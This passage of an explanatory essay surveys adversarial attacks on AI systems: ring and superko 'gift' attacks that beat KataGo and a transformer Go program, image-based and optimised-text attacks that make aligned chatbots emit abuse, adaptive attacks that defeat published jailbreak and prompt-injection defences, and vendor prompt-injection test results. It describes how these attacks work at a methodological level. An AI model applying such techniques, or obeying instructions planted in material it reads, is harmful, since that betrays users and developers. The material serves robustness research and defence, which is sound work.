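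Descriptions of the new program's strength range from professional to superhuman. Based on matches with KataGo networks, the team estimated its Elo rating at 3,863 with 32,768 visits per move and 3,974 with 65,536. The human record was 3,877. The project's *Vision transformer* web page lists 3,877 as the program's own rating at the lower setting, which looks like a mix-up with the human record. A faster but slightly weaker version, estimated at 3,848, reached ninth place on a public Go server and won two of three games against professionals. It lost the third in a notoriously difficult corner opening that had also caused problems for early versions of KataGo. When the same opponent agreed to avoid that opening, the program won. It therefore plays at about the level of the best human players, and probably a little above it at the highest setting.

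The transformer still lost to rings. The team retrained the original ring-building adversary against it, and the retrained attacker won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. Without retraining, the original attacker, which beginners can beat, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits. Pelrine also beat the transformer with a ring, without computer help, and found this easier than attacking the newer KataGo networks.

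Training the attacker took much more compute than training its target. The team used the equivalent of 563 days on one V100 graphics processor to train the transformer, and 409 days to retrain the attacker, which had already used more than 2,200. The result is good evidence that a transformer can have the weakness, but not that an attacker can find it with little compute.

The attacker also beat the transformer on 13-by-13 boards. This weakens one possible defence of the convolution theory, that the transformer's 16 layers are too few to take in a whole board, because that limit should matter less on a smaller board. The team then built an 11-by-11 position that black was winning. With 512 visits, the transformer gave white a 79.9% chance of winning, averaged over ten trials. After the team swapped one stone to break the ring, the estimate fell to 1.7%. This repeats the result of Wu's editing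 test in a network with no convolutional layers. With 2,048 visits, the transformer also evaluated the unbroken ring correctly, giving white a 6.5% chance.

The error therefore still depends on the ring, but it does not require convolution. Wu's explanation, that the network miscounts liberties, may still be right in some form. A transformer also has to work out which stones are connected, and it could learn to add up their liberties along the way and make the same mistake. If so, the mistake is not limited to networks that pass information between neighbours. Someone who had blamed convolution in an earlier discussion commented under *Beyond the Board*, the team's 2024 summary of this work, that he had apparently been wrong.

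Architecture may still affect how vulnerable a program is to ring attacks. The team trained a small convolutional network in the same way as the transformer. Both became more vulnerable to the original attacker as they became stronger, which is the opposite of what the capability version predicts. The convolutional network became vulnerable at a lower level of play, so the transformer may be slightly more robust for its strength. The network in *ResTNet* (2024), which mixes convolutional and transformer layers, played better than a convolutional network and significantly lowered the ring attack's average success rate from 70.44%. Tseng and colleagues point out that it remained vulnerable.

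### What the two kinds of network still share

Tseng and colleagues now mainly suspect self-play. A program that trains this way always faces an opponent with the same strength and misjudgements. If neither side detects that a ring is in danger, neither is likely to build the trap, so the games rarely include a position that would expose the error.

The experiment cannot confirm this, because it changed only the middle of the network. The transformer had the same inputs and output layers as KataGo, used the same kind of search, and learned by the same method. Any of these could contribute to the failure, and Tseng's team also says that deep learning in general may be at fault. The inputs seem the least likely cause. They consist of 22 yes-or-no facts about each point, such as whether a stone stands there, and 19 numbers about the game as a whole, so they contain everything a person would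 need to see the ring.

To test the role of self-play directly, researchers could keep the network and change how it is trained. They could train it against a population of different opponents, as Czempin and Gleave did in their small games, or use a method designed to approach a Nash equilibrium, as other researchers did for Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces. Tseng's team recommends trying such methods in Go but did not try them.

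A simpler way to test part of the explanation is to add rings to training. If programs misjudge rings only because rings rarely come up in training, this should repair the programs. Wu had started doing this within weeks of learning about the attack.

### Patching KataGo

Any Go program will lose to a sufficiently better player, so a loss alone doesn't make it fragile. Tseng and colleagues therefore propose three standards for robustness. The first compares the program with a person of ordinary skill. An imagined observer, who knows where the program is about to go wrong, hands those decisions to the person without giving hints. If the person would consistently turn a loss into a win, the program fails. The second standard is how much computation it takes to train a successful attacker. A copy of the program would win half its games against the original, so an attacker that does as well with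 a small fraction of the original's training has found a real weakness. The third is how quickly extra search during play fixes the problem.

Since December 2022, KataGo's developers have started some of its self-play games from hand-written positions containing rings. The share was 0.08% at first and later grew to a few tenths of a per cent as players online found more kinds of ring. This worked against the original attacker. *Early adversarial training*, another page on the project's website, reports that a KataGo network from May 2023 beat it in 1,882 of 2,000 games, even without search.

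The researchers then trained ring-building attackers further against the defended programs. Each row below gives the result for one of these attackers, and the last column compares the total computation that went into the attacker with the total that went into its victim.

| Defended program | Visits per move | Games the attacker won | Attacker's share of victim's computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
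| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |

A different attacker produced the result for each network in the first five rows, so they do not show KataGo getting worse. The newest attacker was better than the earlier ones. It also won 35% of games against the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits, compared with 27% for the attacker trained against that network. The defence did help. Before it, the original attacker still won 72% of games at ten million visits, while the first retrained attacker won only 7 of 40 against the May 2023 network at 100,000 visits.

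But each repair failed once someone looked for a new attack. In February 2024 Wu added positions from the December attacker's games to KataGo's training. By May, that attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%. The team then took the attacker it had used against the May 2023 network and trained it for another 293 GPU-days, less than 1% of the computation used to train the new KataGo. The attacker learned to make the ring bigger and more oblong, and it won more than half its games against the new KataGo at 65,536 visits, a setting at which KataGo plays far better than any human.

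Pelrine also learned these newer attacks. *Positional adversarial training*, the project's page on them, reports that he failed more than 20 times at 512 visits while trying to copy the December attacker. He finally won by making his last threat against the ring with a move that also threatened to capture something else of value, which seems to have distracted KataGo from the ring. The bigger ring was much easier to use, and he beat the December 2023 network with it on his third attempt, at 4,096 visits.

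### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Hand-written positions cover only the rings that somebody has thought of, so Tseng's team tried a more systematic form of adversarial training. They trained KataGo against the original attacker, then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. In each defensive round, KataGo played 18% of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself, to preserve its skill at ordinary Go.

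In each round, KataGo with 256 visits soon won more than 95% of games against the attacker it was practising against, and it kept beating the attackers from earlier rounds. It rarely reached 100%, which is odd given how badly these attackers play. The training also made it somewhat weaker at ordinary play. When both sides used 4,096 visits, the version from before the nine rounds won 66% of games against the version from after them.

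The last attacker, trained after the final defensive round, still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits. To test how an outsider would do without access to the intermediate versions, the team trained two new attackers against the finished program alone. These won 81% and 91% of games at 512 visits, using 5% and 9% as much computation as their victim, but only 4% and 5% of games at 4,096 visits. So the nine rounds made the program harder to attack when it searched deeply, at least for these two attackers. Longer training might have changed that, because the original attacker had also made little progress for hundreds of GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked.

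Every attacker in this series built rings, which differed in size, position and the shape of the small group inside. These differences hardly matter to a person, because capturing the inside group before the opponent closes in from outside works against nearly all of the rings. An amateur who knows this can defend practically every time, but none of the defended programs were that reliable.

Wu explained the pattern in the discussion under *Beyond the Board*. Rings vary enormously in tactical details, such as how many liberties each group has, whether the ring has a safe space of its own, and whether the group inside is alive. Ordinary fights vary just as much, but self-play produces plenty of them. The network can't apply what it learns from those fights well enough to rings, so it misjudges many kinds, and each attacker settles on the first kind that works. As in his earlier theory, the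 network sees too few rings in training, but this explanation does not rely on convolution.

The scarcity of ring positions in self-play seems to be only part of the problem. It explains why the error went uncorrected for so long, but not why correcting it should take so many examples. By May 2024 KataGo had practised on ring positions for about a year and a half, and the program in the nine-round experiment had spent nearly a fifth of its practice games facing an opponent that was not a copy of itself. Both learned to handle the rings they were shown, but neither generalised to other rings the way a person who understands one ring does.

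Tseng and colleagues leave open the possibility of repair. Defending against known attacks took 282 GPU-days across all nine defensive rounds, far less than the 5,114 spent finding the attacks. With a much faster way of finding attacks, KataGo could practise against many more of them, which might be enough to repair it. The team also suggests letting the defender keep learning while an attacker is probing it. In all of their experiments, the attacker practised against a frozen opponent.

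### An attack without a ring

The team started another attacker from an early version of the original, which had not yet discovered rings, and trained it against the December 2023 network. It found a different weakness and won 91% of games at 512 visits, although 64 visits are enough to make KataGo with that network stronger than any person. Training the attacker took 6% as much computation as training the network.

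The attack depends on the superko rule, which forbids a move that would recreate an earlier position on the board. KataGo adds a stone next to one it already has inside the attacker's area, and the attacker captures both. Capturing one stone in return would repeat an earlier position, so KataGo cannot do it. The attacker uses the free move to rescue a group that should have died. The team calls this the gift attack because KataGo would gain nothing by offering the two stones, even without the superko rule.

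In one game described in *Positional adversarial training*, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98% by move 24. It first offered its opponent two stones at move 206, when this was still harmless. At move 344 the same offer brought a large dead group of the opponent's back to life. KataGo still seemed to be ahead, but it made the same mistake on the other side of the board at move 366 and lost the game.

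KataGo had trained with superko rules, and one of its inputs marks the moves they forbid. Wu found that the network's outputs in these positions did not change when he switched to a different superko rule. His best guess is that the same shape comes up fairly often in ordinary games, where it is harmless because the moves happen in a different order. The network has probably learned that the shape is safe and misses the rare case where the rule reverses the result.

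The error lies only two or three moves ahead, so search corrects it much more easily than it corrects errors about rings. The attacker's win rate drops steeply above 1,024 visits, and Pelrine could reproduce the attack only when KataGo used a single visit per move. After Wu added gift positions to the training, the May 2024 network won all 200 games against this attacker. The attacker also never beat the transformer or the 2022 version of KataGo, even when they used only four visits. Wu found that older KataGo networks misjudge the gift positions too, so the attacker had probably specialised in leading one opponent into them rather than found a flaw unique to that opponent.

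The gift attack is much weaker than the ring attack, but it makes the ring attack harder to treat as an isolated bug. The two errors have nothing in common on the board, yet in both cases the network learned a rule of thumb that almost always holds, and the attacker found a position where it fails.

### KataGo since 2024

Nobody seems to have published a test of a newly trained attacker against any KataGo network later than May 2024. Tseng's team also left out the larger, stronger networks that the KataGo project began releasing that month, because the team's modified code could not run them. The current program's robustness against rings is therefore unknown.

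In the summer of 2026, the KataGo project released networks based on transformers. *Transformers are here*, by AI Sensei, which sells analysis of Go games, reports that they play significantly better at about the same speed and misread complicated fights less often. Better reading of fights might help against rings, but the 2024 transformer was still vulnerable to them.

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one in an official match. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that he had a two-stone head start and had studied the program for months. Many experts had thought even one win would be a success, and some analysts had suggested a person might need six stones. In the deciding game he concentrated on territory and avoided aggressive fighting. He thought KataGo's weakness was being "too perfect", because it takes no desperate risks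 when it is behind.

The match measures KataGo's lead in ordinary play, which may be smaller than people had assumed. It doesn't test robustness, because Shin won by playing good Go from a favourable start.

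## When one model takes text, images and sound, is the image channel the weak one?

An image classifier, a speech recogniser and a Go program differ in their networks, training and outputs, so one may be easier to attack for reasons unrelated to its kind of input. Multimodal chatbots, which accept pictures or sound as well as text, allow a better-controlled test. The same language model writes the reply whichever channel the attacker uses, and the attacker can aim for the same bad reply each time. If image data are to blame, as the modality version claims, attacks should succeed through pictures but fail through words.

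A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. To add pictures, engineers attach a vision network and a small converter, which together turn a picture into embeddings. Comparing image and text attacks on the same model is an imperfect control, because a picture passes through an extra network that may have weaknesses of its own.

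Developers also train chatbots to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests, which they call alignment. By 2023 researchers had fooled text classifiers, but it was unclear whether their methods would defeat this training.

### Pictures worked and text mostly failed

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, used white-box access to try to make language models produce abusive phrases in otherwise harmless conversations. Their two text attacks, both from earlier research, could change up to 30 tokens of the user's message, before or after the question. An attack succeeded if the reply contained the chosen phrase anywhere. This slightly overcounts successes, since in a few cases the model produced the phrase and then retracted it.

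The stronger of the two text attacks had these success rates:

| Model | Training | Changed tokens before the question | Changed tokens after the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Neither chat nor alignment | 67% | 84% |
| LLaMA | Chat only | 2% | 61% |
| Vicuna | Chat and alignment | 6% | 8% |

The weaker attack succeeded on Vicuna in at most 1% of cases. Vicuna is an aligned version of LLaMA, so the drop from 61% to 8% suggested that alignment training gave real protection.

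The team tested the picture attacks on LLaVA, LLaMA Adapter and two versions of Mini GPT-4, all open-source models. They started from random noise and adjusted the pixels for up to 500 steps, using the gradient as attackers do with image classifiers. Every attempt succeeded on all four models, and the changes were small. The average distortion was 0.86 for LLaVA and 2.5 to 3.9 for the others. The paper calls LLaVA ten times as vulnerable, but these averages differ by a factor of three to five.

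MiniGPT-4 adds vision to an unchanged copy of the language model Vicuna. Vicuna had resisted more than nine in ten text attacks, but in MiniGPT-4 it produced abuse every time the attack came through an image. For a while, this was probably the best evidence that the image channel is the weak one.

### A weak attack or a robust model?

The text attacks on Vicuna may have failed because the model was robust or because the attacks were poor. Carlini and colleagues designed a control to find out which. It relies on there being only finitely many short strings of text, so a computer can try a great many of them.

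The researchers took snippets of Wikipedia text that a model almost always continues in the same way. After "Barack", for example, the next word is nearly always "Obama". They then put short strings in front of each snippet and recorded what GPT-2 wrote next, trying every possible string or, where there were too many, a million random ones. A few strings change the continuation. If the text in front is "The first name [", for example, the model will probably close the bracket after "Barack" instead. The researchers made the rarest continuation the target and tested whether the attacks could find a string that produced it.

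Every case therefore had a known solution. Random guessing would hit the target about once in a million strings. The stronger attack solved 11.1% of the cases and the weaker one 3.1%. Even when they could change ten times as many tokens as the known solution needed, they solved only 30.6% and 9.5%, respectively.

These attacks failed because they were too weak to find solutions that exist, not because the model was robust, so their failure on Vicuna is little evidence that Vicuna is robust. But the control does not prove that Vicuna has a weakness. The team ran it only on GPT-2, because brute force takes a lot of computation, and the targets were harmless tokens. They therefore only conjectured that a better text attack might make an aligned model produce harmful output.

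The image attacks gave a second reason to expect this. Pixels affect Vicuna only through the embeddings it receives, so some embeddings must make the language model itself produce abuse, and the vision network cannot be the whole problem. The attacks did not show whether any sequence of real words has a similar effect.

In the talk *Are aligned language models adversarially aligned?*, Carlini reported that an automated text attack from later in 2023 worked on Vicuna and also on commercial chatbots.

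This removed the main support for the modality version, although text and images still differ in how easily an attacker can search them. In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, another talk by Carlini, Gleave asked about the belief that text would be easier to defend than images. Carlini thought it might be, because an image classifier can take in a million continuous numbers, while a text has perhaps a thousand words, each drawn from about a hundred thousand tokens. But he thought text defences would be much harder to check. He could tell within two days whether a defence for an image classifier worked, and doubted anyone could do the same for a language model.

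### Size alone does not make a language model robust

If the capability version is right, better models should resist attacks better. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) measured how robustness changes with size in two families of language models, Pythia and Qwen2.5, with models ranging from 7.6 million to 14 billion weights. Most tasks had a definite right answer, such as whether an email is spam or a film review is positive. The attacks added a short string of tokens that left the right answer unchanged, and the researchers counted only inputs the model had classified correctly before the attack.

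On film reviews, a white-box attack fooled the smallest Pythia model almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. But on spam, a Pythia model with 6.7 billion weights was easier to fool than one with 124 million. Size made no difference when the task was to pick the longer of two words. The pattern was even less clear for Qwen2.5.

Model size is only a rough measure of skill in these tests. The smallest Pythia model classified 98% of ordinary emails correctly and the largest 99%, so the spam results compare models of nearly equal skill. They are better evidence against the claim that bigger models are safer than against the claim that more capable models are safer.

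Size did help consistently in one test, where Qwen2.5 chatbots had to refuse harmful questions. Howe's team attributes this to safety training, which the chatbots had received but the classifiers had not. Their adversarial training experiments fit that explanation, because larger models needed fewer examples, though more computation, to reach the same robustness. On several tasks, five rounds of this training cut the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%.

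This protection carried over only partly to new forms of attack. The models had been trained on strings added at the end of a text. Larger models also resisted strings placed slightly earlier fairly well, but no model reliably resisted a string at the beginning. Similarly, training KataGo against rings had not protected it against rings of another shape.

Howe and colleagues also measured how much computation an attacker needed to keep a 2% success rate as the defender used more computation for adversarial training. At every model size, doubling the defender's computation less than doubled the attacker's. But larger models took more computation to attack from the start. If that trend continues, defenders could eventually have the advantage, although this extrapolates well beyond the models tested.

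Two papers also find that a model's size alone doesn't reliably predict its robustness. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) reports this for Qwen2.5 chatbots with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion weights. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) tested reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training. The middle-sized of three models, with 3 billion weights, was generally the most robust, and one kind of attack succeeded more often on larger models.

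Image models seem to behave differently. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) fits this formula to image models with x weights:

attack success rate (%) = 141.18 − 13.39 log₁₀(x)

Each tenfold increase in size lowers the rate by about 13 percentage points. The formula gives 42% for a model with 25 million weights and 21% for one with a billion. However, the average behind the formula covers random changes, geometric masks and standard collections of corrupted or unusual pictures. These mostly measure how a model copes with difficult pictures rather than with the worst change an attacker could compute. The contrast with language models may therefore come from the tests rather than from the kind of input.

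### Defences that fail when the attacker adapts

Attackers exploit language models in two main ways. In a jailbreak, the user tries to make the model break its developer's rules. In a prompt injection, someone else plants instructions in material that the model reads for its user, such as a web page or an email. By 2025 researchers had published many defences against both, and they often reported attack success rates near zero.

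Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) retested twelve of these defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*. The original tests had mostly used fixed lists of known attacks, or automated attacks that ignored how the defence worked. Nasr's team adapted its attacks to each defence and gave them plenty of computing power, and most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time. Two defences against prompt injection had let through as little as 1% of a fixed set of attacks, but over 95% of the adapted attacks succeeded against them.

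Nasr and colleagues also held a competition with more than 500 human attackers, who succeeded in every scenario they tried, while the fixed attacks succeeded in none. With images, by contrast, simple algorithms find adversarial examples far better than people do. The team describes automated attacks on language models as slow, expensive and less effective than expert humans. Withstanding an automated attack is therefore a weaker test for a chatbot than for an image classifier. The team did not study how much effort each defence adds for an attacker, so a defence that failed here may still be useful against someone with little time or money.

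### What developers report for current models

Chatbots increasingly work as agents that browse the web, write code and operate other software. Developers publish some test results in system cards, the safety documents that accompany a new model. In a comparison from the first half of 2026, VentureBeat found that Anthropic gave prompt-injection results for four settings (tool use, coding, computer use and browsing). OpenAI and Meta each gave results for one setting, and Google gave none.

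The success rate of attacks depends greatly on the setting. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment failed in all 200 attempts. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. After 200 attempts, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without extra safeguards and 57.1% with them. The image channel may explain some of this difference, since agents that use graphical interfaces usually work from pictures of the screen, but the tasks and the permitted actions differ too. An instruction written on a screen is also a different kind of attack from a faint pattern of pixels.

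The number of attempts can matter as much as the setting. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one in a hundred would succeed 99% of the time. The actual rate of 63% suggests that attacks could work in some scenarios but kept failing in others, however often the attacker tried.

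Models released since then do much better. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives results from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, in which an attacker has 15 attempts:

| Model | Developer | At least one success in 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
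| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | 43.9% |

Sol, the most capable of the three GPT-5.6 models, was also the most robust, which fits the finding that larger models are more robust once they have had safety training. The gap between Sol and Opus 5 is larger in relative terms, though, so how a developer trains its models seems to matter more than their general ability.

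OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports rates within 15 attempts of 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for Sol on a Gray Swan benchmark. Sol's rate in the other comparison was 20.0%, so the two tests evidently differed, and the results for Astra and Opus 5 are not directly comparable. The attacks in OpenAI's test came from competitions held by April 2026, months before Astra's release. Nobody had adapted them to Astra, a shortcoming that Nasr's team criticised in earlier tests.

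Browser tests also show clear progress. Anthropic reports that when an adaptive attacker had 100 attempts per environment, 8.0% of attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 alone, and 1.4% succeeded with improved safeguards. For Opus 5, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successes in 129 scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample, the true rate could still be about 2%. The security blogger Bruce Schneier thinks it is impossible to prevent prompt injection in general, but accepts that developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases.

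OpenAI credits part of Astra's improvement to adversarial training against an automated attacker. In an internal test, Astra withstood 99.79% of indirect prompt injections, up from 96.23%. That test used the same family of attackers as the training, so it may overstate the gain. OpenAI's jailbreak tests are more informative because half of the fixed prompts came from an attacker not used in training. Astra still refused at high rates. This is roughly the combination of large models, plenty of data and adversarial training that Christiano had hoped for in 2018.

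The 2023 results show that pictures were then the easier channel to attack, but none of these later results repeats that comparison, so they don't show whether this is still true of the best models. The image test in OpenAI's card combines pictures with forbidden requests and measures whether the reply is safe, but it does not alter pixels to attack the model. The tests with planted instructions don't cover sound. Carlini and colleagues expected that adding audio would open new ways to attack, and the success of attacks on dedicated speech recognisers makes that likely.

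### Is breaking a rule the same failure as misreading a picture?

Nasr and colleagues call jailbreaks and prompt injections "instances of the exact same adversarial machine learning problems" that researchers had studied for a decade. There is a good case for this, since the system does well on ordinary inputs, an attacker searches for an input on which it does badly, and defences that pass weak tests fail against stronger attacks. A meaningless string that makes a chatbot produce abuse also meets the definition of an adversarial example, because a competent person would ignore it. Most prompt injections meet it too, because a human assistant who found a line in a stranger's email telling them to forward their employer's files would not normally obey it.

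In other jailbreaks, the attacker persuades the model by giving a false reason for the request or asking it to play a part. Carlini and colleagues distinguish these "social-engineering" prompts from their own optimised inputs, which did not have to make sense to a person. Con artists fool competent bank clerks with false stories, so a chatbot fooled in the same way may not be making an error that a person would avoid. Some of these prompts therefore fall outside the definition, and a success rate that counts them together with meaningless strings combines two kinds of failure.

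Image classifiers and chatbots also differ in what counts as an error. The correct label for the panda picture doesn't depend on what the classifier's developer wants, while a chatbot may understand a request perfectly and still give an answer that its developer has forbidden. *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* contrasts the simple goal of labelling a picture correctly with the rule that a model should never explain how to build a bomb. Carlini knew of no mathematical function that determines exactly when a reply breaks that rule. Researchers have to rely on human judges, other models or lists of words, and an attack's measured success rate can depend on which they use.

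These are good reasons to distinguish misreading from rule-breaking, but images can also cause rule-breaking, and text can cause misreading. In the 2023 experiment, a picture that began as random noise made chatbots break a rule, although it showed nothing for them to misread. In Howe's experiments, added text made classifiers mistake spam for ordinary email, or the reverse, and no rule against harmful answers was involved. Excluding every jailbreak from the definition would still leave those classifier errors to explain, and images cannot have caused them.

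## Are these failures one phenomenon, and how independent is the evidence?

Attackers have beaten image classifiers, speech recognisers, language models, simulated robots and Go programs. A list that long makes a general weakness look certain, but several of its entries could be much the same result repeated. The cases also differ in almost every respect that might matter:

| System attacked | What the attacker may change | Do people notice? | Does the attack work on other systems? | Convolutional? | Above human skill? |
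|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers | Every pixel, slightly | Usually not | Often | Mostly | About level on some benchmarks |
| DeepSpeech | Every audio sample, slightly | Often, as faint noise | Not with a chosen phrase | No | No |
| Text classifiers and chatbots | A short string of added text | Yes | Sometimes | No | Depends on the task |
| Atari agents | Every pixel, slightly | No | In most games, but less well | Yes | In Pong |
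| Simulated robots | The opponent's movements | Yes | Unclear | No | No |
| KataGo | The opponent's moves | Yes | Rarely, unless someone adapts it | Yes | Yes, by far |
| Transformer Go program | The opponent's moves | Yes | Unclear | No | About level with the best players |

### Small changes and strange situations

The term "adversarial example" covers at least two things here. In the attacks on pictures, recordings and Atari frames, the attacker alters an ordinary input so slightly that its meaning stays the same, yet the network responds very differently. In the attacks on robots and Go programs, the victim receives unaltered data about a situation that the rules allow but that almost never arises, and misjudges it. Text attacks fit neither description well, because the added string is easy to see but doesn't change the right answer.

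This difference matters most to a defender. A rule such as "no pixel changes by more than ε" defines a set of inputs exactly, so a developer can search that set for the worst case and train on it. Nobody can define the set of all strange but legal Go positions that exactly. KataGo's developers trained it on the rings of stones they knew about, but it then lost to attacks that used bigger rings.

A single network can have both weaknesses. Lan and colleagues attacked KataGo by making a small change, in the older sense, to its record of recent moves. Their attack worked when KataGo searched very little, while the ring attack works against deep search too. The two flaws may be unrelated, or they may differ only in how far ahead the damage lies, since search quickly corrects an error that does damage within a few moves.

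In all seven systems, training produced good average performance on the training inputs, and an attacker then searched for inputs on which the system performed badly. This description is accurate but doesn't explain much. A shared mechanism would be a better reason to call these failures one phenomenon, as would a series of successful attacks that no narrower explanation predicted.

### How many tests are there?

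Some invented numbers show why overlap between the tests matters. Suppose that someone begins with even odds between the narrow-defect reading and the view that the weakness is general. Suppose also that a successful attack on a new kind of system is four times as likely if the weakness is general. One success moves the odds to 4 to 1, and four independent successes multiply:

4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256

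Odds of 256 to 1 are a probability of 99.6%, but they assume that the four tests are independent. If the tests overlap, the first success makes the later ones likely whether or not the weakness is general. If each later success is only 1.5 times as likely with a general weakness as without one, the odds fall to 4 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 13.5 to 1, or about 93%. If the last three tests merely repeat the first, the odds are 4 to 1, or 80%.

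The attacks on Atari agents nearly repeat the attacks on image classifiers. Someone who thought only convolutional image networks were flawed would also have predicted their success, so it is little evidence of a more general weakness.

Speech is a better test because, although the attacker still follows a gradient to change many numbers slightly, the network is recurrent and the output is a sentence. The text classifiers in Howe's experiments differ more from image classifiers because they are transformers and the attacker has to add whole tokens.

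The robots that receive positions as input differ most clearly from image systems. Their inputs contain no pixels, their networks use no convolution, and the attacker neither edited their inputs nor used their gradients. The masking experiment also traced the runner's falls to the numbers describing its opponent, so the properties of images cannot explain them.

Go resembles the image case more than the robots do, because KataGo processes the board with a convolutional network. It therefore matters a lot that Tseng and colleagues found ring attacks still worked on a transformer without convolution. The commenter under *Beyond the Board* who stopped suspecting that convolution was to blame added that the attack on the transformer looked distinctly different, so the original attack might still have depended partly on convolution. KataGo's creator replied that the new attack also targets a ring.

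The robot and Go results also overlap with each other. In each, the victims learned by self-play and the attacker trained against a frozen copy of the victim, and several researchers worked on both. If self-play is an unusually fragile way to train, the two results are closer to one piece of evidence than two.

Some evidence suggests that the ring failure does not require self-play. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, the paper on the mixed network ResTNet, Ju, Wu and colleagues trained two networks for the full-size board on a million games between strong human players, with no self-play. The ring attack still had an estimated success rate of 70.44% against the purely convolutional network, based on 24 games supplied by Wang and colleagues. Large rings are rare in human games too, so the failure may come from a shortage of examples in both kinds of training.

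Training against a variety of opponents has not removed the problem either. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares several methods for training agents in a two-player game, including two that build up a population of opponents. Nearly all of these methods produced agents that were harder to exploit than one trained alone. But every finished agent lost more than half its games to a new opponent trained against it.

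Another kind of dependence comes from what researchers choose to publish. If failed attacks stay unpublished, a published success is likely on either view and should be only weak evidence for choosing between them. This worry is reduced somewhat because the field has reported some clear failures, such as the adversary's poor results against the four-legged wrestler.

The general view came from attacks on image models, so those attacks can't also test it. The Atari attacks add little, and the speech attacks count as part of a test. The attacks on text models, the robots and the transformer Go program count as nearly one test each, though the last two overlap somewhat. That makes about three tests instead of seven. If each test favored the general view by four to one, an invented figure, three independent tests would favor it by 64 to 1. Because these tests overlap, the combined figure would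 be lower. The evidence is still strong, but much weaker than it would be if every successful attack were an independent test.

Nearly all of the attacked models are also neural networks trained with gradient-based methods. The evidence for other kinds of machine learning is older and more limited, and comes mainly from attacks on linear classifiers, nearest neighbour and the speech recogniser Sphinx.

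### Candidate common causes

Researchers have not agreed on why adversarial examples exist, as two recent papers with rival explanations acknowledge. The theories also cover different parts of the evidence.

The linear calculation, in which many small effects add up, covers images, Atari frames and, as long as any error counts, speech. It doesn't cover the simulated robots, which have too few inputs, or Go, where the input can't change by a small amount because a stone is either on a point or not. The explanation is incomplete even for images. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, point out that attacks taking many small steps work better than attacks taking a single large one. If networks were close enough to linear, the single step should work about as well.

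Their own explanation is geometric. Each picture in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour pictures, consists of 3,072 numbers. Photographs of real cats vary in only about 10 to 20 independent ways, depending on the measure, but the images that a standard network labels "cat" with more than 90% confidence vary in about 3,060. These images nearly fill the space of possible pictures, and most of them look like noise to people. A photograph of a dog is therefore very close to an image that the network confidently labels "cat".

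A simplified model shows how the number of dimensions affects distance. If the "cat" region is an ellipsoid with d dimensions in a space of D dimensions, the expected squared distance from a random picture to the region is roughly

(D − d) / 6 + a term that depends on the size of the region

With D = 3,072 and d = 20, the first term is about 509 and the second is zero. That is almost the distance between two random pictures, 512. When the region extends in every dimension, the distance falls to about 50.

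Salvatore and colleagues then compared 18 networks and found that the more robust ones had confident regions with fewer dimensions. Even in the most robust network, these regions had about 250 dimensions, far more than the set of real photographs has. This is only a correlation, and adversarial training might shrink the regions and improve robustness without one causing the other. All the tests used images, but the researchers think something similar is likely in language, where a great many meaningless strings may lead a model to the same next word.

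*The Role of Input Dimensionality* (2026) varied the resolution of pictures while keeping their content the same. As the resolution of one collection rose from 64 to 400, the average squared change needed to cause an error fell about fifteenfold, from 0.000667 to 0.0000432. Some earlier proofs that adversarial examples are unavoidable assume that each class of pictures is spread widely through the space of possible pictures. The paper finds that real pictures don't meet this assumption, yet smaller changes still caused errors at higher resolutions across several network designs and defences. The best parallel outside images is the game in which the attack worked only once the players could send each other enough different messages.

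The natural explanation for the failures of the robots and the Go programs is that their training lacked rare situations. This also fits attacks that put strings of gibberish in an email or add a computed pattern to a picture. However, Salvatore and colleagues cite work that also found adversarial examples among natural-looking pictures, so unfamiliar inputs can't be the whole cause. KataGo's continued losses after long practice on rings also need further explanation.

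High dimensions and situations missing from the training data may be closely connected. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes an experiment by Gilmer and colleagues that used no pictures. A network had to tell which of two spheres in a high-dimensional space a point lay on, one with a radius of 1 and the other with a radius of 1.3. A person would have noticed that there were only two radii. After training on a million points, the network made no errors on 10 million new ones, but the boundary it had learned was wrong along most of its axes, so some points on each sphere were on the wrong side of it.

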